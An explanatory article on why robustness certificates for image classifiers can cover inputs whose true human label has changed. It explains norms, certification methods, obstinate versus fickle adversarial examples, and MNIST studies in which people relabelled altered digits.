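# Distance-oracle misalignment: when a robustness certificate covers inputs whose true label has changed

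## What a robustness certificate guarantees

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A digit classifier, for instance, takes a small greyscale image and returns one of the ten digits. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make such a network return the wrong class. Many defences against these changes looked sound until somebody built a stronger attack. Robustness certificates are meant to end this cycle. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given input, whatever method an attacker uses.

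The certificate proves that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the certified region, but not that this answer is correct. If people would label some inputs in the region differently from others, the certified answer is wrong for some of them. This can happen because the usual measures of distance do not follow the boundary between the true classes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) named this mismatch distance-oracle misalignment in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The oracle is the source of true labels, which in practice is the agreed judgement of human labellers. Formally, it is a function O that assigns every possible input either a class or the answer "no valid class", for images that nobody could read as a digit. Below, f(x) is the classifier's prediction on an input x, and O(x) is the true label.

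### Distances, balls and certificates

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, commonly running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Changing the image means adding a second list, called the perturbation. For example, a perturbation might brighten one pixel by 0.3, darken another by 0.4 and leave the rest alone. A norm measures the perturbation's size.

- The L_0 norm counts the changed pixels, so its value is 2.
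- The L_2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of 0.3² + 0.4², which is 0.5.
- The L_infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.4.

The perturbation ball around x contains all inputs within a chosen distance of x, called the radius, epsilon. Balls with similar radii can contain very different inputs if they use different norms. The images in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. An L_infinity ball of radius 0.3 allows all 784 to shift by 0.3 at once, which gives a perturbation with an L_2 length of 8.4. An L_2 ball of radius 1 allows a single pixel to change from black to white, or a hundred pixels to change by a tenth each. Certificates therefore convert poorly from one norm to another. A theorem in *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), stated for norms in general, implies that an L_2 certificate of radius 1 on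 an MNIST digit covers L_infinity perturbations only up to 1/28, or about 0.036.

A certificate at radius epsilon is a proof that f(x') = f(x) for every x' within epsilon of x. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes such certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that any certificate issued is correct, but the lack of one proves nothing because the method may have missed a proof that exists. Results are usually summarized as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius. One MNIST classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined has a certified accuracy of 87% at an L_infinity radius of 0.4, so for 87% of the test digits, its answer provably stays at the test label even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4.

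### Bounding the network layer by layer

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and then, typically, applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) trains certifiable networks with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through these steps instead of a single value. For an L_infinity ball, each pixel's range starts as its own value plus or minus epsilon. At a weighted sum, the method treats the midpoints of the ranges as an ordinary input, then multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights and adds them up. It applies a ReLU to both ends of each range. If the lowest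 score in the predicted class's final range exceeds the highest score in every other class's range, no input in the ball can change the prediction.

Suppose a toy network takes two pixels, with values 0.6 and 0.2, and epsilon is 0.1. Its one hidden unit subtracts the second pixel from the first and applies a ReLU. Before the ReLU, the unit's interval has midpoint 0.4 and half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so its value lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. If class A's score equals the hidden unit's value and class B's score is always 0.1, then A's lowest possible score, 0.2, is still higher than B's, so the prediction A is certified.

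The same toy example shows why the method is incomplete. If B's score is half the hidden unit, A wins at every point of the ball, but B's range runs from 0.1 to 0.3 and overlaps A's because separate ranges do not capture that the two scores rise and fall together. Gowal and colleagues certify this case by bounding the difference between the scores directly. Earlier layers still lose precision in a similar way, and later methods reduce that loss by using linear bounds instead of fixed ranges. The leading tool of this family, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025 (Le and Cao, 2026, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*).

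For L_infinity balls these methods now work well. L_2 balls are harder, because the corners of a box drawn around an n-dimensional ball are the square root of n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call tight L_2 verification at scale an open challenge, although their method raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% on five networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

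An experiment by Le and Cao helps show what a certified radius measures. They trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, stopped each at about 99.4% accuracy, and tried to certify 100 test digits on each. At an L_infinity radius of 0.007, they certified 54.3% of the digits on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks. Because the digits and their true labels were the same for all ten, this spread must come from the networks and from how easily the verifier handles them, not from how far each digit lies from some other digit.

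### Randomized smoothing

The other main approach ignores the network's insides. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any base classifier, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation sigma to many copies of the input, and let the base classifier vote on the noisy copies. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the most votes. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then provably gives the same answer everywhere within an L_2 distance of

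R = (sigma/2)(Phi^-1(pA) − Phi^-1(pB)),

where Phi^-1(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With sigma = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two Phi^-1 terms are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. On an image with pixels from 0 to 1, that is slightly more than turning one black pixel white.

The formula comes from a worst case, which is easiest to see with two classes. Adding a perturbation delta to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by delta. Among all base classifiers that give the winning class a probability of at least pA in the original cloud, the one that gives it the lowest probability in the shifted cloud has a flat boundary at right angles to delta. That lowest probability is Phi(Phi^-1(pA) − |delta|/sigma), where |delta| is the L_2 length of delta. It stays above one half as long as |delta| is below sigma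 × Phi^-1(pA), which is again 1.16 in the example. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

A neural network's exact vote probabilities can't be computed in practice, so the method estimates them by sampling. In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and 100,000 to put a lower bound on pA, accepting a 0.1% chance that the resulting radius was too large. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at an L_2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. The amount of computation is still the main complaint, and Zargarbashi and colleagues say a typical certificate takes about 2,000 runs of the network per input.

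### Where the oracle comes in

Layer-by-layer bounding needs the network's weights, the input and epsilon. Smoothing needs sigma and the base classifier's votes. The only human judgement involved is the test label of the original input, which the researcher compares with f(x) to compute certified accuracy, and no labeller checks any other input in the ball.

Suppose people call an input A only if the first pixel is brighter than the second by more than 0.3, and B otherwise. The toy network's starting input, (0.6, 0.2), is then an A. The input (0.5, 0.3) is a B, but it lies inside the certified ball. The proof that the network answers A there is valid, even though the correct answer is B.

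A classifier can make two kinds of mistake near an input that it gets right. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) names both. In each, x' is an input that the attacker is allowed to produce by changing the original.

- A fickle adversarial example has f(x') ≠ f(x) while O(x') = O(x). The prediction moved and should not have.
- An obstinate adversarial example has f(x') = f(x) while O(x') ≠ O(x). The prediction should have moved and did not.

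Their examples come from text, where certificates also exist and cover sets of word substitutions. A network classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. After the word "difference" in one of them was changed to "sameness", the network still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

Older papers use other terms for fickle and obstinate examples. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls fickle examples "perturbation-based", and Tramèr and colleagues call them "sensitivity-based". Both papers call obstinate examples "invariance-based". Work on language also uses "over-sensitive" for fickle and "over-stable" for obstinate.

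The definitions of these terms do not match exactly, and two details matter when comparing results. Tramèr and colleagues require the new label of an invariance-based example to be a valid class, so a smudge that makes a 3 unreadable does not count. For a sensitivity-based example, they require only a changed prediction inside the ball and assume the true label stays the same. Read literally, this definition counts a classifier as fooled when an attack has turned a 3 into a 5 and the classifier correctly answers 5.

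A certificate proves that the model's prediction stays the same throughout the ball. The ball therefore contains no fickle examples, and any input in it whose true label differs from the center's is an obstinate example.

### Three meanings of adversarial error

Much of the confusion about what certificates guarantee comes from the ambiguity of the word "error". In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature by what each one compares to the new prediction f(x').

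| Meaning | x' counts as an error when | In a certified ball around a correctly classified x |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x') ≠ f(x) | never happens |
| Corrupted instance | f(x') ≠ O(x) | never happens |
| Error region | f(x') ≠ O(x') | happens wherever O(x') ≠ O(x) |

The last column follows in two steps. The certificate gives f(x') = f(x), which rules out prediction change. Correctness at the centre gives f(x) = O(x), so f(x') = O(x), which rules out corrupted-instance error. The prediction f(x') then equals the true label O(x') exactly when O(x') = O(x), so the three meanings agree throughout a certified ball only if the true label is constant in it. Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity" and note that it does not hold in general.

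The meanings can differ widely. Diochnos and colleagues calculated the gap for rules that read a string of bits and answer yes only if certain bits are all 1. If the true rule checks 5 bits and the learned rule checks 100, their formulas show that changing the learned rule's prediction takes about 50 bit flips on average, while reaching an input where the learned rule is wrong takes at most 6.

Conversely, a perfect classifier can look fragile. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls corrupted-instance error "constant in the ball" and error-region error "exact in the ball". Its example is parity, where the label indicates whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so a classifier that is right on every input has the worst possible constant-in-the-ball risk at a radius of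 one bit, and no input can have a certificate. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) observes that once the ball covers the whole space, the best function is a constant one by the constant-in-the-ball standard and the true labelling by the exact-in-the-ball standard.

Certificates do not target error-region error because, as Gourdeau and colleagues point out, exact-in-the-ball risk at x requires true labels throughout the ball. For images, people would have to label an endless supply of altered pictures. Constant-in-the-ball risk requires only the label of x, which the test set supplies. It is a reasonable substitute as long as the radius is small enough that the true label does not change within the ball, and somebody has to check that it is.

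Researchers also disagree about whether an input whose true label has changed is an adversarial example. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, use a definition that requires the true label to stay the same, so a label-changing perturbation "cannot be adversarial". *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) imposes the same requirement. Jacobsen and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues use a broader definition that covers any input designed to draw a wrong answer, including obstinate examples.

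The disagreement is mostly about the definition of "adversarial example". Muthukumar and colleagues themselves point out that a classifier with a constant prediction across too large a ball must be wrong on the inputs in it whose true label has changed, and that robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness. Still, for the same classifier and the same proof, the claim "no adversarial examples within radius 0.4" can be true under the narrow definition, which covers only inputs that change the prediction, and false under the broad one, which also covers inputs that change the true label but not the prediction.

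### Certificates for inputs that someone has already attacked

Research papers certify clean, labelled test images, but a deployed system receives images that have no labels and may have been attacked. Cullen and colleagues argue that this undermines the common description of a certified radius as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example. The radius actually bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction. An attacked image can also be certified, and the nearest different prediction may then be the correct one.

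Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate by itself doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the input. They illustrate this with a classifier that gives every input the same class with probability 0.75. With sigma = 0.5 and a runner-up class at 0.25, the smoothing formula assigns a radius of 0.34 to every image, attacked or not. They add that published radii could help attackers by showing them where not to search. They also respond to the argument that partial protection is still better than none, saying that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other safeguards. This response is a prediction about how people will behave, not a property of the proofs.

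The setup of Zargarbashi and colleagues qualifies their conclusion. Suppose an attacker can move the clean image by at most r, and the received image has a certificate at radius r. Distance is symmetric, so the clean image lies inside the ball around the received one, and the classifier gives both the same prediction. Any attack therefore did not change the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers with a known limit. However, the defender has to assume a value for r, and the argument recovers only the prediction for the clean image, which may itself be wrong. The argument also does not address misalignment, because other inputs in the ball may belong to another class even when the image at the centre is clean and correctly classified.

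## Why a distance ball cannot follow the true class boundary

A certificate around a correctly classified input covers wrong answers only if its ball reaches an input of another class. The label-change distance, which Tramèr and colleagues write epsilon*(x), measures how far away the nearest such input is:

epsilon*(x) = the smallest |delta| for which O(x + delta) is a valid class other than O(x).

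Here |delta| is the size of the perturbation in whichever norm the certificate uses. The definition does not involve the classifier, so a digit has only one label-change distance in each norm, although its certified radius may differ from network to network.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates, and the true label is positive if the first coordinate is above zero and negative otherwise. Under the L_infinity norm, the input x = (0.5, 0) has epsilon*(x) = 0.5, because (0, 0) is negative and no closer point is. The point (0.5, 3) is still positive, although it is at distance 3 from x.

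For real images, nobody can calculate epsilon*(x), because O is human judgement. An upper bound is easier to get, because a single label-changing image at distance d is enough to prove that epsilon*(x) is at most d, as (-0.1, 0) does above. A lower bound would require showing that people would give the same label to every image in a ball around x.

### Too small a radius and too large a radius

Definition 3 of Tramèr and colleagues calls a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same true label are closer to x than any input with a different one. In symbols, whenever O(x1) = O(x) and O(x2) ≠ O(x),

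dist(x, x1) < dist(x, x2).

The distance is misaligned if this fails for even one choice of x, x1 and x2. In the example it fails for x1 = (0.5, 3) and x2 = (-0.1, 0), because x1 is at distance 3 from x and x2 is at distance 0.6. Chen and colleagues use the same comparison for sentences. Their attacker may replace every word with a synonym but only one word with its antonym, so if distance is the number of changed words, the sentence that keeps its label can easily be farther from the original than the one whose label changes.

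When a distance is misaligned at x in this way, no choice of radius works well. The table shows what happens around (0.5, 0).

| Radius | Range of the first coordinate in the ball | Share of the ball that is truly negative | Does the ball contain (0.5, 3)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | none | no |
| 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.2 | 1/7 | no |
| 3 | −2.5 to 3.5 | 5/12 | yes |

At radius 0.4, every input in the ball is positive, so a certificate for the answer "positive" is correct throughout but gives no protection outside the ball. For example, a classifier might answer positive when the first coordinate minus 0.2 times the second is above zero. The lowest value of this expression in the ball is 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02, so the certificate holds. At (0.5, 3) the value is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the classifier wrongly answers negative. This fickle example exists because the classifier gives a little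 weight to the second coordinate, which has no bearing on the label. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, proved more generally that a single unnecessary feature can be enough to stop a classifier from being robust by the oracle's own measure of similarity. For handwritten digits, they give the example of background pixels, which people ignore when deciding whether an image is a 0.

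At radius 0.7, the ball contains (-0.1, 0), so any classifier certified as "positive" at this radius gives the wrong answer at that point. The perfect classifier, which returns the sign of the first coordinate, cannot have such a certificate, so it counts as a failure in certified accuracy. A certificate at this radius still doesn't cover (0.5, 3). Covering that point takes a radius of 3, and the certified answer is then wrong on five twelfths of the ball.

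When the radius is below epsilon*(x), a classifier may or may not be wrong on label-preserving changes outside the ball. The perfect classifier, for example, has a certificate at 0.4 and is right everywhere. But when the radius is at least epsilon*(x), a classifier that is right at x and has a certificate must be wrong somewhere in the ball.

If a certified ball around x has a radius larger than epsilon*(x), then by the definition of epsilon*(x) it contains an input with a different valid label, and that input is an obstinate example. The certificate proves that the example exists, so no attack on the classifier is needed. A single label-changing image is an obstinate example for every classifier that labels x correctly and has a certificate covering that image. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to find faults in certified digit classifiers.

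The argument extends to a whole test set. Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 90% at some radius, and people find label-changing inputs within that radius for 25% of the test inputs. Then at least 15% of the test inputs must be in both groups, and each of these has an obstinate example. Beyond a certain radius, a higher certified accuracy therefore means more proven errors. Jacobsen and colleagues describe the extreme case, a classifier that gives every input the same answer. No perturbation can change its prediction, so it is as vulnerable to obstinate examples as a classifier can be.

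The dilemma comes from requiring one answer throughout the ball. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) drop that requirement for perturbations that change the label assigned by a reference classifier, such as a person. They prove that if the reference classifier is Bayes optimal, meaning that no other classifier makes fewer errors on average, then minimizing ordinary error and the revised adversarial error together always yields a Bayes optimal classifier. Accuracy and robustness then no longer conflict. In the two-coordinate example, the perfect classifier meets the revised requirement at every radius, including 3. The later paper *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* similarly distinguishes "oracle-invariant" from "oracle-sensitive" perturbations.

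The revision specifies what a robust classifier should do, but it helps little with certification because checking it still requires true labels throughout the ball.

### Misalignment is nearly universal, but harm depends on the radius

Almost any distance fails Definition 3. If a 3 fades gradually into an image that is not a 3, at some point people stop calling it a 3. The images just before and just after that point are almost identical, but the oracle labels them differently. The image just before it is therefore much closer to a non-3 than to many other 3s, which violates the definition. The same argument works for every norm and practically every task, because it needs only a class with some variety and a gradual path out of it.

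Knowing that a norm is misaligned with human labels is not enough to determine whether a particular certificate is safe. The fading 3 may even turn into an unreadable smudge, which counts as a different label under Definition 3 but is not considered in epsilon*(x).

A certificate is harmful at a particular input x if its radius there is at least epsilon*(x), the distance at which the true label first changes. In the two-coordinate example, the L_infinity norm is misaligned, but a certificate of radius 0.4 at (0.5, 0) is still correct for every input it covers. The same radius at (0.1, 0) is harmful because the label changes at distance 0.1.

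Suggala and colleagues give a condition under which using a single radius epsilon for a whole task is harmless. The Bayes optimal classifier must assign the same label to an input and every other input within epsilon of it, except for a set of inputs with probability zero. Even the ordinary requirement of a constant answer within that radius leads to Bayes optimal classifiers when this margin condition holds, but it may not otherwise.

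Real tasks are unlikely to meet such a strict condition exactly. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) therefore measures how badly a task violates it. The paper defines the margin rate as the probability that an input lies within distance r of another input that the Bayes optimal classifier labels differently. If every input has one definite label and the margin rate at r is 1%, then any classifier with the lowest possible robust error at radius r agrees with the Bayes optimal classifier on at least 99% of inputs.

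They show that for some tasks, even with a clear gap between the classes, a radius slightly above the safe value makes the most robust and the most accurate classifiers disagree on half of all inputs. For example, two equally likely inputs might have different labels and lie at distance 1 from each other. If the radius is above 1, the ball around each input contains the other, so a classifier that gives one input's label to its whole ball mislabels the other input. The most robust classifier therefore mislabels half the data, even though another classifier could label all of it correctly.

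Chowdhury and Urner conclude that robustness is local and that the required radius should vary with the input. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by observing that large balls of one fixed radius overlap across classes.

### Images at equal distances

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate misalignment with two photographs from ImageNet. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one, a perturbation with an L_2 size of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in the other, a perturbation of size 22. They also added random noise of the same L_2 size to each original, and the noisy versions still look like a goldfinch and a hermit crab. A classifier that is constant over a ball of radius 19 around the first photograph has to label the pineapple a goldfinch. If it instead labels the pineapple correctly, it has no guarantee against noise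 of that size.

The L_2 norm can't distinguish faint noise across a whole photograph from a larger change confined to one patch, because it adds up squared changes without regard to where they fall. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has about 150,000 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, noise of L_2 size 19 changes each value by about 0.05. Changing only about 4,000 values by 0.3 each gives the same L_2 size, and those values fit in a square patch about 37 pixels wide. Any collection of photographs with small objects will contain some where a patch of this size covers the object.

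The pair puts upper bounds of 19 and 22 on the label-change distance of two photographs. The smoothing certificates described earlier had radii of only 0.5 to 3, so the pair does not break any existing ImageNet certificate. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the tradeoff was not yet visible on such tasks, because nobody could train ImageNet models with more than negligible robustness.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, had already asked whether a small L_p distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. They show that it is not necessary, using CIFAR-10 images of a dog and a horse that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. The results look much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values differ, the L_2 distance is at least 15.83 out of a possible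 55.43, and some value changes by at least 0.87 out of 1. An L_infinity ball large enough to cover this change would contain nearly every possible image.

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies, with 399 participants in total, to test whether a small distance is sufficient. Each participant saw one kind of image and chose among ten labels. The images were of three kinds: unaltered, altered to fool a neural network, and altered to fool people as well, at similar or equal distances. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the original label.

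| Images and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L_0, just under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L_infinity distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits are the clearest case. A member of the team edited 75 of them by hand, changing an average of 4.48% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784. The participants' majority vote did not match the original label for any edited digit. Participants rated their certainty at 4.19 out of 5 on average, so they evidently saw different digits rather than smudges.

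The photographs are harder to interpret. An algorithm produced both kinds of altered photograph, which differed mainly in whether it raised or lowered a standard score of structural similarity to the original. Confidence fell to about 3 out of 5 for the images meant to fool people. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from images that people could not recognize at all, which do not count towards epsilon*(x). The altered images in the last column were also meant to change the network's prediction, so they are evidence about human labels but not a set of obstinate examples.

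Sharif and colleagues note that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, but might also exclude the successful attacks on networks that researchers want to study.

### An aligned distance requires a perfect classifier

Constructing an aligned distance, one that matches human labels where norms do not, is as hard as constructing a classifier that agrees with the oracle on every input. Tramèr and colleagues prove this in Lemma 4 by showing how to turn either one into the other.

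With an aligned distance, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier can correctly label every input that has a valid label, using only one correctly labelled example of each class. For digits, that means ten images. The classifier measures the distance from a new input x to each stored example and returns the label of the nearest. If the true label of x is y, only the stored example of class y shares that label, so by Definition 3 it is strictly closer to x than any other stored example. The classifier therefore returns y.

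Now start with a perfect classifier, so that f(x) = O(x) for every x. Define

dist(x, x') = 0 if f(x) = f(x'), and 1 otherwise.

Inputs with the same true label as x are at distance 0, and inputs with a different true label are at distance 1. The distance is aligned because every input that shares x's label is closer to x than any input that doesn't.

This second distance shows how much alignment requires. Its ball of radius 0.5 around a 3 contains every image that people would call a 3 and no others, so a certificate for that ball would prove that a classifier recognizes every possible 3.

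Wang and colleagues give the oracle its own distance, and they anticipate the objection that anyone who could model the oracle would not need a learned classifier. They reply that in some security tasks the oracle already exists as a machine. For example, someone can determine whether a PDF file is malicious by opening it in a virtual machine and observing what happens, but people use learned classifiers because they are faster. In such a task, anyone willing to run the computation can obtain the 0-1 distance. For images, the oracle is a person, and no program can exactly reproduce that person's labels.

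The lemma proves that two problems are equivalent, but not that either is impossible. It also depends on a definition of alignment so strict that even a distance based on the right feature fails to meet it. In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate fully determines the label. Suppose the distance between two points is the absolute difference between their first coordinates. The point (0.5, 0) is then 4.5 from the positive point (5, 0) but only 0.6 from the negative point (-0.1, 0), so this distance is misaligned too.

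The lemma also does not rule out a distance that only improves on an L_p norm, which is what the proposed replacements aim for. Suppose we know only that the second coordinate matters much less than the first, so we divide changes in it by ten before taking the larger of the two changes. The harmless point (0.5, 3) is now at distance 0.3 from (0.5, 0), while the nearest negative point is still at distance 0.5. The new distance is still misaligned, because the positive point (0.5, 100) is at distance 10, farther than the nearest negative point. But a certificate of radius 0.4 around (0.5, 0) now covers (0.5, 3), and every input in its ball is still positive.

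## Searching a certified ball for label-changing digits

A label-changing image counts against every certificate that covers it, so anyone judging a certificate can look for such images without access to the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues did this for MNIST, which was then the only image task with strongly robust classifiers. Because human labels are expensive, they made one set of altered digits and tested every classifier on it.

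### Building a digit that people read differently

The simplest search checks whether any training image of another class lies inside the ball around a test digit. On MNIST this finds nothing. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the L_infinity distance from each test digit to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.812, about twice the largest radius that anyone certifies on this task, so a useful search has to create new images. The distances are this large because MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, and two images are nearly 1 apart if one has ink at any pixel where the other has none.

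Tramèr and colleagues' program starts with the training images of every class except the test digit's. It rotates each one by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to 6 pixels, shears it by up to 20% and resizes it by up to 50%. The researchers assume that these changes preserve the label, since a slightly tilted 3 is still a 3. From the enlarged collection, the program picks the image nearest to the test digit in the chosen norm. Discarding the 20% least typical training images beforehand made the search succeed more often. The search takes several minutes per digit, mostly to align the images.

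The next step depends on the norm. For L_0, which counts changed pixels, the goal is to change as few pixels as possible. The program marks the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, sorts them into clusters, and applies every combination of clusters to the test digit. In one example, an 8 and its nearest 3 differ in three clusters, which gives eight candidates. Changing one cluster is enough to turn the 8 into a 3, and changing another only adds unnecessary pixels to the bottom of the 3.

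Showing people every candidate would be slow, so the program ranks the candidates with a generative network, which has learned to produce digits of a given class and can score how plausibly an image belongs to that class. Pruning halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful L_0 examples had a median of 25 changed pixels, about 3% of the image.

Under L_infinity, every pixel can change by up to epsilon regardless of how many others change, so the program doesn't need to prune any changes. It picks a target class that tends to give convincing results (for a 1, always a 7 or a 4) and moves each pixel towards its value in the target image, as far as the budget allows. With a budget of 0.4, a black pixel where the target has ink rises to 0.4, and a white pixel where the target has none falls to 0.6. With a budget of 0.3, the values are 0.3 and 0.7, so the new strokes are much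 fainter than the remains of the old ones. This probably explains much of the difference between the results below for the two radii.

One of the researchers also altered 50 randomly chosen test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. They made whatever changes seemed to them to turn each digit into a different one.

### Asking people for the new label

Tramèr and colleagues recruited 40 people to label the images, because neither the program nor the person using the editor can decide whether an altered image has a new true label. Each person labelled 100 digits, half unmodified and half drawn at random from the altered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose the same digit and that digit differed from the original.

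| How the digit was altered | Number of digits | Share with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| L_0, by program | 100 | 55% |
| L_infinity 0.3, by program | 100 | 21% |
| L_infinity 0.3, by hand | 50 | 26% |
| L_infinity 0.4, by program | 100 | 37% |
| L_infinity 0.4, by hand | 50 | 88% |

The unmodified digits served as a control. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling cannot explain the changes in the table.

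The L_0 figure and the automated figure at 0.3 probably come from a looser rule than the 70% threshold. For L_0, the paper reports 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without consensus, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 digits. An earlier version of the study, by Jacobsen and colleagues, reports 48, 34 and 18 in its text but 55% new labels in its table. For L_infinity at 0.3, that version reports 14 new labels in its text but 21% in its table.

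Both versions test the classifiers on every image whose most common human label differs from the original, with no 70% requirement. The counts of 55 and 21 probably follow this rule, while 48 and 14 are the counts at 70%. The classifier results support this, because one network agreed with people on 80% of the changed L_0 digits, which is possible for 55 images (44 of them) but not for 48. If so, a third of the automated successes at 0.3 would not count under the 70% requirement.

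Forty people each judged 50 altered digits, for a total of 2,000 answers. If these were spread evenly over the roughly 400 altered images, each image got about five answers, and meeting the 70% threshold took at least four people out of five. One person's answer could then decide whether an image counted as a success.

### How ordinary and robust classifiers did

Tramèr and colleagues next ran six classifiers on the altered digits. One was an undefended network. Two had been adversarially trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the input to raise the model's error while staying inside the ball. A fourth, L_0 Sparse, uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels.

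The other two, ABS and Binary-ABS, come from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). ABS learns what the digits of each class look like and picks the class that best reproduces the input. Binary-ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white.

For the digits that the program altered successfully, the table gives the share on which each classifier agreed with the new human label. An asterisk marks changes that the defence was not designed to withstand, either because they use a different norm or because they exceed its radius.

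| Classifier | L_0 (55 digits) | L_infinity 0.3 (21 digits) | L_infinity 0.4 (37 digits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L_0 Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| PGD, L_infinity 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| PGD, L_2 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

All six classifiers agreed with people on 99% of unmodified digits. On the digits altered under L_infinity, the two classifiers most robust in that norm, Binary-ABS and PGD at 0.3, did worst. Under attack at a radius of 0.4, Binary-ABS still gets 60% right when scored against the original labels, but it got 8% right on the 37 digits that people read differently after a change of the same size.

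Rounding explains why Binary-ABS does so badly. When the program adds ink at 0.4 and fades old ink to 0.6, rounding turns the added ink back into black and the faded ink back into white, which restores the original digit exactly. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of images that people read as different digits, such as a 1 and a 4, but that become identical after rounding.

The percentages are less precise than they look. In the middle column, one digit is worth almost 5 points, and ABS and the undefended network differ by four digits. The columns are also not directly comparable, because the digits at 0.3 have changed so little that they are harder for a classifier. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a larger change is more likely to alter a network's prediction as well as a person's, which is why most classifiers seem to do better at 0.4 than at 0.3.

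The comparison with the undefended network also depends on which undefended network is used. Jacobsen and colleagues reported the same L_0 results as the later paper for all five defended classifiers, but their undefended baseline scored only 54% on L_0, below ABS and one of the PGD networks. At L_infinity 0.3 it scored 0%, no better than any of the others. The later paper's undefended network, a ResNet-18, scored 80% on L_0 and 33% at L_infinity 0.3. These comparisons can't show that the defences caused the errors, because the networks differ in design as well as training.

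### Obstinacy grows with the training radius

Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained networks that differed only in the L_infinity radius of their adversarial training, which ranged from 0 to 0.4. As the radius rose, the networks agreed less with people on the label-changing digits. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

Adversarial training caused harm beyond the training radius, even though it gave almost no protection there. A network trained at 0.2 kept the original label on only 6% of digits under a PGD attack at 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on label-changing digits at 0.3 and 0.4. Choosing a training radius below the label-change distance therefore does not avoid the problem, at least with this kind of training.

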